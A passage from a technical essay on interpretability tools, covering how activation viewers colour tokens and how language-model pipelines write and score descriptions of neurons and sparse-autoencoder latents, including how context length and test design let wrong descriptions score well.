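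Other work suggests that many latents need very little context. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had a language model describe 100 latents of Gemma-2-2B. The model started either from inputs containing only a start marker and a single token, or from ordinary Neuronpedia examples. They scored each description by whether the latent was active on new prompts that fitted it and inactive on similar prompts that didn't. Descriptions based on single tokens scored 72.7%, and those based on full examples scored 82.1%. After the model revised the descriptions, the scores were 88.5% and 91.4%.

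So single tokens are a good starting point on average. But the scores don't put an upper limit on k*, because the model could add context while revising its descriptions, and a description may score well on short test prompts while missing what the latent does in long documents.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere studied whole layers and found that in early ones, a word's influence falls roughly exponentially with distance. If it halves every ten tokens, for example, a word 100 tokens back has about a thousandth of the influence of the current one. In later layers, the decline is closer to a power law, which is much slower at long distances. If influence is proportional to 1/distance, a word 100 tokens back has a tenth of the influence of a word ten tokens back. How far back influence extends in later layers also depends more on boundaries such as the ends of sentences. *Layer-wise Positional Bias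 in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) estimates how much each input position contributes to the next-word prediction through each layer. Neither method shows how many units in a layer differ from the average.

*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) provides some evidence for single neurons. It used a search algorithm to write 12-token prompts that strongly activated particular neurons, then tried 32 substitutes for each token. A neuron in layer 2 depended mostly on tokens near the end of its prompt. Neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier tokens, the layer 17 neuron especially. This fits the pattern in *Neuron to Graph*, but it covers only three neurons, and 12-token prompts can't show whether any of them would use text from a hundred tokens earlier.

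### Limiting the description instead of the model

An experimenter can also leave the model's input unchanged and limit how much of the text a description may refer to. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this for a single weight, a fixed number by which a model multiplies an input. The model was trained on Python code with about 99% of its weights forced to zero. A neuron in that model may still have several nonzero input weights, so the result applies to only one part of a neuron.

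This weight makes the model less likely to predict a closing quotation mark while a string, the text between quotation marks, should still continue. In Python, the same mark opens and closes a string, so the current token isn't enough to tell whether a string is open.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim had a language model write short programs that predict where the weight matters. To score a program, they first removed the weight everywhere and measured how much the model's prediction error rose. Then they restored the weight only where the program said it mattered. "Recovery" is the share of the added error that this undoes. "Inverse" is the share undone by restoring the weight everywhere else instead. The score is

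score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A perfect program has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, so it scores 1. The pass mark was 0.75. The best program scored −0.98 when programs could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use up to eight earlier tokens.

A negative score means the program selected the wrong places. Suppose removing the weight everywhere adds 100 units of error, and restoring it in the places the program selects raises the added error to 198. Recovery is then 1 − 198/100 = −0.98. This can happen because the weight improves some predictions and worsens others, and the program selected mostly places where it worsens them.

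The gap between the two scores exaggerates how much the earlier tokens help. A program that picks a single place where the weight has no effect has a recovery of 0 and an inverse of 1, so it scores 0. The language model's best attempt using only the current token scored lower than this useless program, so someone who tried longer could easily have improved on it. A fairer comparison is between 0.83 and an unknown score of at least about 0.

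The higher score is still good evidence that nearby text helps predict where this weight matters. It doesn't show that the weight depends on only eight earlier tokens, because the model had its usual input throughout. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found no program that tracked whether a string was open for any of the weights they studied, and they note that their format can't easily express this. A program limited to eight tokens could only guess from the nearby text whether a string that began thirty tokens earlier was still open.

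## Colour scales and token highlighting

Once a viewer has cut a snippet, it still has to turn each token's activation into a shade. A simple rule is

intensity = min(1, max(0, a / M))

Here a is the activation at the token, and M is the activation that gets full colour. Negative activations get no colour, and activations above M get the same colour as M. In the chess example, M was 6.8, the highest activation in the passage. A builder could also set M to the unit's highest activation anywhere in the corpus, or to the highest activation of any unit in the layer.

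### The choice of maximum

Suppose a snippet peaks at 1.0, the unit's maximum over the corpus is 10 and the layer's maximum is 50.

| M is the maximum of | M | Colour at the snippet's peak |
|---|---|---|
| the snippet | 1 | 100% |
| the unit | 10 | 10% |
| the layer | 50 | 2% |

If M is the snippet's maximum, every snippet with any positive activation has a fully coloured token, so weak examples look as strong as the strongest ones. This does little harm on a page of top examples, whose peaks are usually close together. It does more harm on pages that also sample weaker activations, as those of Bricken and colleagues do, because an example from the middle of the unit's range may be about something quite different from one at the top.

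If M is the unit's maximum, readers can compare colours across snippets. But they can easily overlook a 10% tint on a white page, so a unit that stayed at 1.0 throughout a paragraph would look inactive.

Scaling colours by a layer-wide maximum is meant to make different units comparable, but the comparison can be meaningless. Doubling a gated neuron's w_in (one of its two sets of input weights) and halving its output vector would double its activations, and so the strength of its colours, without changing the model's predictions.

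Still, a layer-wide maximum would have helped with the Apollo Research page whose top activations were rounding errors. The unit's own maximum was about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so either of the other rules would give full colour to the ampersand in "Bed & Breakfast". A layer-wide maximum would correctly leave the page white.

It isn't always clear which activation, M, a viewer shows in full colour. Garde and colleagues, for example, don't specify it for DeepDecipher. On a page from Neuroscope, Neuronpedia, OpenAI's viewer or sae_vis, a reader can often work out the rule by comparing two examples with different peaks. If a snippet peaking at 2.0 is as dark at its peak as one peaking at 8.0, the page probably scales each snippet separately. The top examples are a poor test because their peaks can be too similar. If colour is scaled to the unit's maximum, peaks of 7.4, 7.1 and 6.8 get 100%, 96% and 92% of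 full colour, which few people could tell apart by eye.

### One outlier can fade the whole page

A unit's ordinary top examples might peak at around 10, while one strange token in the corpus has an activation of 100. With M set to the unit's maximum, that token is dark and the peaks of the ordinary examples drop from full colour to about 10%, even though the unit and the ordinary text are unchanged.

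Such outliers often occur on the first token of a text. If the neuron imagined earlier activates at 12.0 on the first token and at most 3.0 after it, later tokens would never get more than 25% of full colour. Extending the corpus can also make colours fainter, because new text can raise the maximum but not lower it.

A builder can avoid this by setting M to something less sensitive, such as the unit's tenth-highest peak, and giving everything above it full colour. Readers then cannot see differences above M, so 10 and 100 in the example would look the same.

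Text that readers test themselves can also exceed the top of the colour scale. Thompson and colleagues found that the strongest dataset example for neuron 1000 in layer 3 of Pythia-12B had an activation of 4.6, and their search algorithm produced prompts with higher activations. If M, the activation shown in full colour, were 4.6, all of those prompts would reach full colour and the reader couldn't tell which was strongest. Printing the activation next to the snippet solves this and most of the other problems in this section.

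### Thresholds and curved scales

Many tokens have small activations that a builder may want to hide. One option is a display threshold, for example no colour below 10% of M. Another is a curved scale, such as the square root of a / M, which makes small activations easier to see. For the chess passage, with M = 6.8, these give:

| Token | Activation | Plain scale | With a 10% threshold | Square root |
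|---|---|---|---|---|
| chess | 1.2 | 18% | 18% | 42% |
| lost | 0.6 | 9% | 0% | 30% |
| her | 0.3 | 4% | 0% | 21% |
| queen | 6.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| to | 0.4 | 6% | 0% | 24% |
| pawn | 4.1 | 60% | 60% | 78% |

The threshold makes the page cleaner, but a white token can now have a nonzero activation. If M is the snippet's maximum, the cutoff also varies between snippets. A token with an activation of 0.6 is white in this passage but would have 60% of the full colour in a snippet that peaks at 1.0.

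The square root makes the unit's slight activity on "chess" easier to notice. It also makes "her" look a fifth as strong as "queen", when the real ratio is less than a twentieth. People tend to read a shade as a proportion, so designers ought to label curved scales.

A stepped scale gives each range of activations a single colour. kkrampis, in *Peering into LLM models*, modified Neuroscope to show activations above 3.5 in red, those from 3 to 3.5 in orange, those from 0 to 3 in grey and negative ones in blue. An activation of 2.9 therefore looks the same as one of 0.1 but different in kind from one of 3.1. Because the limits are fixed, each colour stands for the same range in every picture, but a neuron that never exceeds 2.5 would be grey and blue throughout, even on its strongest examples.

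### Negative activations

A one-colour scale leaves every token with a negative activation white. This matters little for GPT-2's neurons, whose activations cannot fall below about −0.17, but it matters more for gated neurons and for directions whose negative values can be as large as their positive ones. On one page from Apollo Research, a unit has an activation of −2.59 on "backs", just after "running". A one-colour scale would make that token look the same as one with zero activation.

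A two-colour scale gives negative activations their own colour. The *text_on_color* function in Penzai, a toolkit for inspecting neural networks, uses this kind of scale by default. It sets the lower limit to minus the upper limit, so zero falls in the middle. If the user supplies a lower limit, the function switches to a scale that runs in one direction. CircuitsVis, the library that GLUScope uses for its colours, also accepts negative values.

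Some tools instead stretch the scale from the lowest value in a passage to the highest. The code of maze-dataset, a library for studying models that solve mazes, colours tokens by

intensity = (w − min) / (max − min)

where w is the token's value. The recipe snippet from Apollo Research shows how much the choice matters. Its activations run from −0.30 to 1.50:

| Token | Activation | One colour | Two colours | Lowest to highest |
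|---|---|---|---|---|
| . | −0.17 | 0% | 12%, negative colour | 7% |
| a | 1.04 | 69% | 69% | 74% |
| large | 1.50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| bowl | 0.36 | 24% | 24% | 37% |
| the | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 19% |
| broccoli | −0.30 | 0% | 20%, negative colour | 0% |

With the stretched scale, "the" is shaded at 19% of full colour although its activation is almost zero, and "broccoli" is white although it has the strongest negative activation in the snippet. The scale is even more misleading for a unit that is active throughout a passage. If all activations in a DNA sequence lie between 6.0 and 6.4, the token at 6.0 is white and the one at 6.4 is dark, so the unit looks selective when it is active on every token.

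A two-colour scale can also mislead if zero isn't in the middle. Cardiff NLP's documentation for its Dialz library describes a scale that runs from red at the minimum score to turquoise at the maximum. If someone set these limits to a passage's own extremes, say −0.1 and 1.5, a token at −0.1 would be full red and look strongly opposed to whatever drives the token at 1.5.

A symmetric scale makes the weaker side look pale when the other side is much stronger. For the neuron connected with "again", M would be 5.12, the size of its strongest negative activation, and the interpretable cases would get at most 31% of the full colour intensity. Gerstner and Schütze colour only the tokens with the sign combination the reader is viewing. This keeps the other cases from distracting the reader, but a white token may still have a large activation with a different sign combination. Readers can also use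 a bar above the text to display the numbers behind the activation.

### Colour shows where a unit was active

An earlier word with no colour may cause the activation shown on a dark word, but readers naturally assume the unit is responding to the dark word itself.

Take an invented neuron that responds to the novel *Lord of the Flies*. For simplicity, each word is again one token. The middle column gives the activation at each token, and the right one gives the activation at the last token after an experimenter replaces the token in that row with an unrelated word:

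| Token | Activation at the token | Activation at the last token after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lord | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| of | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| the | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Flies | 8.0 | 0.2 |

The neuron's activation depends on both "Lord" and "Flies", since replacing "Lord" reduces it by 95%, almost as much as replacing "Flies". But a viewer would colour only "Flies", and a reader might well conclude that the neuron responds to insects.

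This pattern is expected in a causal model. At "Lord" the model has not yet received "Flies", so the neuron cannot distinguish the novel from *Lord of the Rings*. A neuron that responds to a phrase can become selectively active only once the phrase is nearly complete, so the colour tends to fall on the last word.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a latent in Claude 3.5 Haiku that activates on eyes, both in prose and in faces drawn with keyboard characters. In such a drawing it activates on the "@" that stands for an eye, but not on an "@" by itself. An underscore, a line with slashes for the forehead and two "@" signs were enough to activate it. When the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face, the activation disappeared, even though the face was as complete as they could make it.

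Anthropic's researchers found much the same with SVG, which describes pictures in code. In one drawing of a dog, the circle for the nose came before the eyes, and no latent connected with noses activated. When they moved that line below the eyes, one activated. Someone who saw the circle highlighted in the code might think that the latent responds to circles, or to a particular radius. Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like preliminary findings from a colleague, but the comparison is direct because the researchers changed the order of the text and looked at the same latent again.

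Colour can also give too much weight to long words. In the maze-dataset code, each coloured box's width depends on the token's length, with a minimum for short tokens. A twelve-letter word at half colour can therefore catch the eye more than "a" at full colour. User studies would be needed to show how often this, or any of the scales above, misleads readers. When they published DeepDecipher, Garde and colleagues described its usability as broadly untested.

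### Colouring by importance

A viewer can colour each token by how much replacing it lowers the activation at the peak, rather than by where the unit was active. For *Lord of the Flies*, "Lord" would be coloured at 95% intensity, "Flies" at 98% and "the" at 5%, so the reader would see the title.

Thompson and colleagues built a display like this for their 12-token prompts. For each token, it shows two results from the 32 replacements they tried:

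colour = a(original) − lowest activation among the 32

height = a(original) − highest activation among the 32

The colour therefore gives the drop under the worst replacement, and the height of the bar gives the drop under the best one. Suppose the original activation is 5.0:

| Token | Activations after replacement | Colour | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| B | 0.2 to 4.9 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
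| C | 4.7 to 4.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Token A is dark and tall, so none of the 32 alternatives works nearly as well. Token B is dark but short, so the position matters, though at least one other token works almost as well. Token C hardly matters. A token can't be both pale and tall, because the drop under the best replacement can't be larger than the drop under the worst.

Their published prompts include some pairs that differ in a single token, so readers can check a few replacements by hand. For one neuron in layer 27, a prompt ending "Jace is the best m" has an activation of 2.27. Replacing the final "m" with a full stop lowers it to −0.11, whereas replacing "best" with "surprise" raises it to 3.02. If "surprise" were among the 32 candidates for "best", the formula would give "best" a negative height. A display that shows only drops would hide that a different word activates the neuron more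 strongly.

Thompson and colleagues picked the 32 candidate replacements with the same calculation that their search algorithm uses to propose better prompts, so these candidates probably activate the neuron more than random words would. The display may therefore understate how much an ordinary replacement would lower the activation.

### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues most closely examined neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. They ran their search 60 times from different random starting points, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Prompts that activated the neuron strongly contained phrases such as "so for example" (7.34), the Spanish "ejemplo" (7.64) and the misspelling "Exsample" (5.04). Almost every prompt with an activation above 5 had something to do with examples, but many unrelated prompts also activated the neuron at levels below 5.

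With the scale's maximum, M, set to 10.2, an activation of 5 is shaded at about half intensity, so a reader could learn to distrust anything paler. If M were each snippet's own maximum, an unrelated prompt that peaks at 4 would look just as dark as "so for example", and the reader could not see the boundary.

The paper's coloured displays show other neurons, in layers 2, 3, 12 and 17, but importance colouring could also be useful for this one. One of its prompts ends "path. ex. if" and has an activation of 6.29. The peak is probably on the last token, in which case ordinary colouring would highlight "if" and leave "ex." pale or white. Replacing each token in turn would show whether the activation depended on "ex.".

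Replacing one token at a time might still give the wrong result for the prompt that ends "(ie example, if", which has an activation of 6.71. Thompson and colleagues suspect that the neuron responds to several phrases and activates more strongly when a prompt contains more than one. If "ie" or "example" alone is enough for most of the activation, replacing either one causes only a small drop, and both look unimportant. The ten British spellings in the earlier example would look unimportant for a similar reason.

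Words that the tokeniser splits in two cause the opposite problem. Replacing either half destroys the word, so both halves look essential and a reader may count one cause twice. Thompson and colleagues mention a related problem with their search algorithm, which has difficulty replacing one two-token word with another because it changes only one token at a time.

### The cost of importance colours

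Activation colours need no extra computation, because the tool has already recorded the activations. Importance colours with 32 replacements per token need 12 × 32 = 384 extra runs for a 12-token prompt. A 128-token prompt with its peak at the end needs 4,096 runs of 128 tokens each, about 524,000 tokens in total. Twenty such examples take 10.5 million tokens for a single unit, more than three times what Neuronpedia runs for a whole set of latents. Using one replacement per token would reduce the total for twenty examples to about 328,000 tokens, but the result would then depend heavily on which replacement the builder chose.

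Testing pairs of tokens would catch the case of "ie" and "example", but it takes far more computation. A 12-token prompt has 66 pairs, and with 32 candidates at each position, each pair has 1,024 combinations, for a total of 67,584 runs.

The extra computation is easier to justify when a reader asks for one explanation at a time. A University of Virginia page runs GPT-2 in the reader's browser. When the reader clicks on a token, the page masks it, runs the model again and shows the predictions that the token had boosted in green and those it had suppressed in red. A viewer could do the same for a unit's activation instead of the model's next-word predictions. Inseq, a library for measuring how much each input token contributes to a model's output, uses a red and blue scale that fades out in the middle, so tokens with middle values stay uncoloured. It also lets the user set the lower limit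 of the scale.

For units that are themselves part of an attention block, two displays take less computation because they don't need a new run for every replacement. Neuronpedia's dashboard for one such type, Lorsa, shows attention patterns when the reader hovers over a top activation token. For SAEs trained on attention blocks, McDougall added a display to sae_vis that shows the position that contributed most directly to the activation. But both displays point to a position in the text, and the vector there may already contain information from earlier words. In the chess passage, a unit might draw on the vector at "lost", where an earlier layer had copied in "chess", and the display would then highlight "lost".

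## When a language model reads the examples

An explainer receives its examples as plain text, without colours, an expand button or a test field. Whoever writes the prompt chooses the examples, the amount of text around each peak and the format of the activations. A human reader can often look further when a snippet is puzzling, but in most of the methods below the explainer must describe the unit using only the text in the prompt.

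### One prompt, step by step

For the invented chess latent, a program picks the top examples, with peaks of 7.4, 7.1, 6.8 and so on, and cuts each to five tokens, so the third is again "she lost her queen to".

The program then has to write down the activations. In the method that Bills and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2023, each token has its own line, followed by a tab and its activation, scaled to between 0 and 10. If the program divides by the latent's maximum of 7.4, multiplies by 10 and rounds down, the explainer reads:

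```
she     0
lost    0
her     0
queen   9
to      0
```

Rounding down removes the small activations on "lost" and "to", as a colour threshold would.

Choi and colleagues found that explainers had difficulty with such lists. They kept the text in one piece and put double braces around tokens above a cut-off, which they adjusted so that at least three tokens had marks. If that minimum applies to each example, the snippet becomes:

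```
she {{lost}} her {{queen}} {{to}}
```

"Lost" now looks as important as "queen", although its activation is less than a tenth of that for "queen". In the full 17-token passage, the three marks would fall on "chess", "queen" and "pawn", which would make the answer obvious.

In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI used double angle brackets, with the option of marking only tokens above a chosen share of the example's maximum. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed this into a full pipeline that also lists the strength of each marked token:

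```
she lost her <<queen>> to
Activations: ("queen", 9)
```

The explainer might return "references to queens and royalty" from any of these prompts. To score a description, Bills and colleagues gave it to a second model, the simulator, which used it to predict the activation at every token of some test texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in proportion and about 0 if they are unrelated.

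### The settings in use

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of course notes, reports that OpenAI's researchers ran the model on 50,000 texts and used the top 20 for descriptions, because strong examples worked better than random ones. The notes don't give the length of the texts.

Choi and colleagues sampled between 10 and 20 of a neuron's top examples for each prompt, so the prompts differed and usually produced different descriptions. They generated 25 descriptions for each neuron and sign, and kept the one with the highest simulation score. Scores can vary widely. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. The highest-scoring description listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", and the lowest-scoring one mentioned technical information and official documents.

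Paulo and colleagues ran their models on 10 million tokens in 256-token windows. Their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received 40 examples of 32 tokens each. The active tokens could be anywhere in an example.

Neuronpedia offers several methods for generating explanations. One follows OpenAI's method with its default prompts. A modified version from May 2025, *np_token-act-pair-logits*, also gives the explainer the output tokens that the unit most promotes. Three other methods use 24 tokens around the peak. Neuronpedia describes the first, *np_max-act*, as forcing concise descriptions. The second, *np_max-act-logits*, adds the ten most promoted output tokens and is meant to replicate how Anthropic labelled latents for its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents influence one another. The third, *np_acts-logits-general*, uses the same material as the second but gives fewer instructions,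 for use with stronger explainers.

| Method | Text per example | Examples per prompt | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | — | from the top 20 | a number from 0 to 10 for each token |
| Choi and colleagues | up to 95 tokens, 30 of them a fixed preamble | 10 to 20, from the top | double braces |
| Paulo and colleagues | 32 tokens | 40, from various parts of the range | angle brackets and numbers |
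| Neuronpedia, three methods | 24 tokens around the peak | — | a separate list of peak tokens |

Examples cut at varying positions can include context that a snippet centred on the peak always leaves out. If "24 tokens around the peak" means about twelve on either side, Neuronpedia's explainer would be shown "chess", nine tokens before "queen", but never the same word 20 tokens before the peak. With 32-token examples and the peak at a random position, a word 20 tokens earlier appears in (32 − 20) / 32 = 37.5% of them, or about 15 out of 40. The explainer might still ignore the word, because Paulo and colleagues instruct it to look for what the examples have in common, and most of them lack it.

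Neuronpedia's method for stronger explainers appears to favour the text after the peak. In one case, the explainer never reached a final description, and the site shows its unfinished reasoning in place of a label. The reasoning repeats the contents of the prompt, which include ten peak tokens, the ten tokens right after them, ten promoted output tokens and the texts. The prompt does not list the tokens right before the peaks, so the explainer had to find those in the texts.

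The required length of the description also limits what a label can convey. Labels from *np_max-act* include "office", "many", "Copyright" and "self". Three latents, in layers 19, 23 and 27 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, are all labelled "cute". All three may respond to that word in any context, but if one responded only to "cute" in descriptions of animals, a one-word label couldn't include that detail, even if the explainer had noticed it.

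### Latents that never activate in short windows

The length of the text windows given to the model under study also limits what an explainer can describe. Paulo and colleagues collected activations for an SAE with 131,000 latents per layer, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. With windows of 256 tokens, an average of 15% of the latents in each layer were never active. With windows of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% were never active. The shorter windows therefore produced no examples for about 13,000 latents per layer that were active in the longer ones.

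Most of the tenth of latents that seemed to need more than 256 tokens of text can probably activate within 256 tokens, given the right kind of text. When Paulo and colleagues kept the windows at 256 tokens but switched from their web sample to the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% of latents were silent. One possible reason longer windows helped is that common but weak clues can add up over more text. Neither comparison measures whether latents that activate in 256-token windows have stronger or more typical examples in longer ones.

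### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of computation, so EleutherAI proposed two simpler tests. In detection, a scorer model receives the description and several unmarked texts, then decides whether the unit is active anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, the texts contain marked tokens, and the scorer decides whether the marks are correct.

Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* gives the formula for its version of fuzzing:

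score = (TP / P + TN / N) / 2

P is the number of texts in which the unit is active, and TP is how many of those the scorer identifies. N and TN are the same counts for texts in which the unit is inactive. Neuronpedia uses 100 texts of each kind. It takes the active texts in equal numbers from ten parts of the unit's range and marks random tokens in the inactive ones. If the scorer gets 90 of the active texts and 70 of the inactive ones right, the score is (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.80. Guessing gives about 0.5. When Paulo and colleagues scored descriptions they had assigned to latents at random, the median was 0.51 on both tests.

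Detection measures whether a description identifies the right texts, and fuzzing measures whether it identifies the right tokens. A description can do well on one and badly on the other. Paulo and colleagues report a latent that is active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento…". Their explainer described it as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information, in a formal or descriptive tone. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, since "is" is that kind of verb, but 0.43 on detection, slightly worse than guessing. It was too vague about the surrounding text, so it also fitted many texts in which the latent was inactive.

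### Top examples or the whole range

Paulo and colleagues describe two latents from the Gemma 2 SAEs with 131,000 latents. Together, the two examples show how much the choice of text examples can matter, and that neither choice is always better.

The strongest examples of a latent in layer 8 nearly all contain "buffer", in phrases such as "buffer zone" and "buffer acids". An explainer given only these examples described the concept of something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range also include "buff", "buffet", "rebuffs" and Buffy the vampire slayer. When given examples from the whole range, the explainer mentioned both buffers and other words such as "buffs" and "Buffy".

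A latent in layer 32 gave the opposite result. The explainer described food and events involving food, often with leftovers, when given the top examples, but gave only a vague description of words before or after prepositions and articles when given a random sample.

| Latent | Examples in the prompt | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "buff" | whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| "buff" | top | 0.80 | 0.74 |
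| food | whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| food | top | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The explainer probably overlooked a clue that was visible in the random sample. The weaker food examples are unlikely to have been too short to show any food, provided that Paulo and colleagues tested these latents as they tested others, on 100 active texts spread evenly over the range and 100 inactive ones. To get a detection score of 0.89, the scorer had to recognise at least 78 of the 100 active texts, even if it got every inactive text right. Only ten of the active texts come from the top tenth of the range, so the scorer could recognise most of the weaker examples as food-related once it had the right description.

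These are single cases that Paulo and colleagues chose as illustrations. In their test of more than 500 latents, descriptions from top examples scored lower on average than descriptions from the whole range. The descriptions from top examples were better at rejecting texts in which the latent was inactive, but missed more of the weak activations. Sampling the whole range at random or taking equal numbers of examples from each part of it made little difference. EleutherAI's earlier results for GPT-2 support the same conclusion.

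The comparison is not quite fair to top examples, because the test texts came from the whole range of activations, and EleutherAI notes that examples resembling the test should produce higher scores. Descriptions from top examples may be better if a researcher only wants to know what the strongest activations mean. Paulo and colleagues say the effect would disappear if they scored only the strongest activations.

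In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid forcing several patterns into one description. Their explainer first lists everything that might explain a neuron's top examples. Other models then break the list into separate conditions and group similar ones, and each group gets its own description. This gave around 5 descriptions per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and 2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The method would suit the "buff" latent if the prompt included the other words. But it starts from the strongest examples, so it cannot find a pattern that occurs only at weaker activations.

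### The effect of context length

Paulo and colleagues also slightly varied the length of their examples and changed how many they used, but neither change had much effect. With 40 examples, the median scores were 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, and with 60 they were 0.75 and 0.73.

Distant text could still matter despite this result, because a slight change to 32 tokens can't reveal a latent that depends on a word 200 tokens back. The median is also insensitive to a minority of latents, so if one in ten needed much more text, describing all of those correctly might move the median by only a point or two.

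Paulo and colleagues think examples of 32 tokens are enough for most latents, but they expect their pipeline to do badly on latents that are active over longer contexts, which they leave for future work. They keep the examples short to limit cost. Forty examples of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens, which is enough for only five examples of 256 tokens. Longer examples would therefore mean using fewer of them or a more capable and expensive explainer, and the current settings already cost about $200 per million latents.

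A better explainer alone doesn't seem to help much. Descriptions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had median scores of 0.75 on both tests, and those from a human had 0.75 and 0.74. Llama 3.1 70B's scores were almost the same. The examples may not have contained enough information for any of them to do better. The scorer's mistakes could also have limited the scores, and Paulo and colleagues note that they had not adapted their prompts to Claude.

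### How a wrong description can score well

When Neuronpedia was still a game in which players competed to describe neurons, its founder wrote that OpenAI's simulation scoring often ignored the context of tokens. If a neuron's top examples contained "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best description would be "cat" with a colour before it, but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher.

Suppose that "cat" follows a colour in all the top examples and that none of the random texts mentions a cat. The plain description, "cat", and the better one, "cat after a colour", then predict the same activations, so they should get the same score. In "a blue cat slept here", the real activations might be 0, 0, 10, 0, 0. Given the plain description, the simulator predicts exactly that, and the correlation is 1. The better description mentions colours, so the simulator might also put a 3 on "blue".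 The correlation then falls to 0.95, and the plain description scores higher.

To prevent this, the test needs texts that mention cats without a colour, but random texts seldom do. Paulo and colleagues note more generally that most latents are active in less than 0.1% of their data, so random texts rarely show whether a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in certain surroundings. If "queen" makes up one token in 50,000, a hundred random texts of 32 tokens have a 6% chance of containing it at least once. A very common word, such as the "is" in the example above, will appear in many of the inactive texts, which is how detection could expose that vague description.

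OpenAI apparently ran into this in 2023, since Bills and colleagues' list of contributors credits Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and first noticing that descriptions were too broad. EleutherAI uses a similar example, a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A description that mentions only "stop" would still get a high simulation score, because the latent is active on almost every "stop" in the test texts.

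When the important text is outside the snippet, the test can even favour the wrong description. Suppose the chess latent is active on "queen" only in texts about chess, and compare two descriptions:

- "the word 'queen'"
- "the word 'queen' in texts about chess"

The test uses 100 short snippets in which the latent is active and 100 random snippets in which it is not. Only 40 of the active snippets contain any sign of chess, such as "pawn" or "checkmate", and none of the random ones contains "queen". The scorer always applies a description correctly to the text it is given.

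With the wrong description, the scorer accepts all 100 active snippets and rejects all 100 random ones, for a score of 1.00. With the right description, it still rejects all the random snippets but accepts only the 40 active ones in which it can detect chess, so the score is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.70. A researcher who generated both descriptions and kept the higher-scoring one would discard the right one. Generating more descriptions wouldn't help, because the wrong one already has the highest possible score.

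An obvious reply is that this is the fault of the test texts, and that longer passages or better counterexamples would expose the mistake. The reply is correct, but the two remedies do different things. Suppose the longer passages always show whether the subject is chess, and the contrasting passages all contain "queen" in texts about monarchs or bees:

| Test | "the word 'queen'" | "'queen' in texts about chess" |
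|---|---|---|
| Short snippets, random counterexamples | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Long passages, random counterexamples | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short snippets, contrasting counterexamples | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Long passages, contrasting counterexamples | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With longer passages, the test no longer marks down the right description, but it still gives the wrong one full marks. Short contrasting passages are enough to show that the wrong description is wrong, so a builder with a limited budget should start with those. The right description gets an accurate score only when the passages are both longer and contrasting.

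Human ratings aren't a simple solution. Paulo and colleagues had people judge 81 descriptions against 700 texts. The ratings agreed fairly well with fuzzing (rank correlation 0.69) and somewhat less well with detection (0.59). But the raters judged how a description related to the text they were shown. Someone who sees "she lost her queen to" and the description "the word 'queen'" would have good reason to give it the highest rating.

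### Why a low score doesn't identify missing context

For other units, missing context leads to a low score. If a latent tracks open quotations, for example, the explainer might find no pattern in its snippets, or invent one, and the description might score 0.55. A researcher can't tell from this score that the snippets were too short.

A score may also be low because the unit responds to several unrelated things, or because the explainer missed a visible pattern, as it seems to have done with food. Or the scorer may do the task badly. On feature descriptions for GPT-2, EleutherAI found that its fuzzing test largely failed to detect wrongly marked examples, even though the wrong marks were on random tokens.

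The unit may also be easier to describe by its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma 2 9B produce words connected with reputation but has no simple interpretation based on the preceding text. Its detection score was 0.6. Longer examples would probably not have helped much, but a list of the output tokens it promotes, like the one in Neuronpedia's newer prompts, might have.

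This matters because pipelines use scores to sort descriptions. Paulo and colleagues argue that scoring that takes little compute makes it easy to filter out bad descriptions, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats the units they described as meaningless. A filter that removes every description scoring below 0.7 may drop those of most units that track open quotations, while keeping "the word 'queen'" with its perfect score. The remaining descriptions would then make it seem that the model's units depend on little besides nearby words.

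### Tests that can find missing context

EleutherAI tried a test that doesn't rely on existing snippets. A language model reads the description and writes ten new texts that should activate the latent, and the researchers run the original model on them. If the description were "the word 'queen'", most of the texts would probably be about monarchs, so the chess latent would stay inactive and the description would fail. In a sample of 300 descriptions for GPT-2 latents, a significant fraction led to texts that did not activate the latent. EleutherAI suggests that these descriptions may lack critical context, or that the model writing the texts may not have been good enough.

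This kind of test can also give wrong results. For the "stop" latent, the writer might put "don't" before every "stop" without being told to, and the overly broad description would pass. If a latent activates only after 300 words of quotation, a correct description will fail unless the writer writes texts that long.

Counterexamples can also come from text that activates latents with similar output directions, since a good description should distinguish a latent from its neighbours. Paulo and colleagues say earlier work found that a significant fraction of descriptions couldn't do this. EleutherAI tried the method but didn't fully account for text that activates both a latent and its neighbour, which is a correct example rather than a counterexample.

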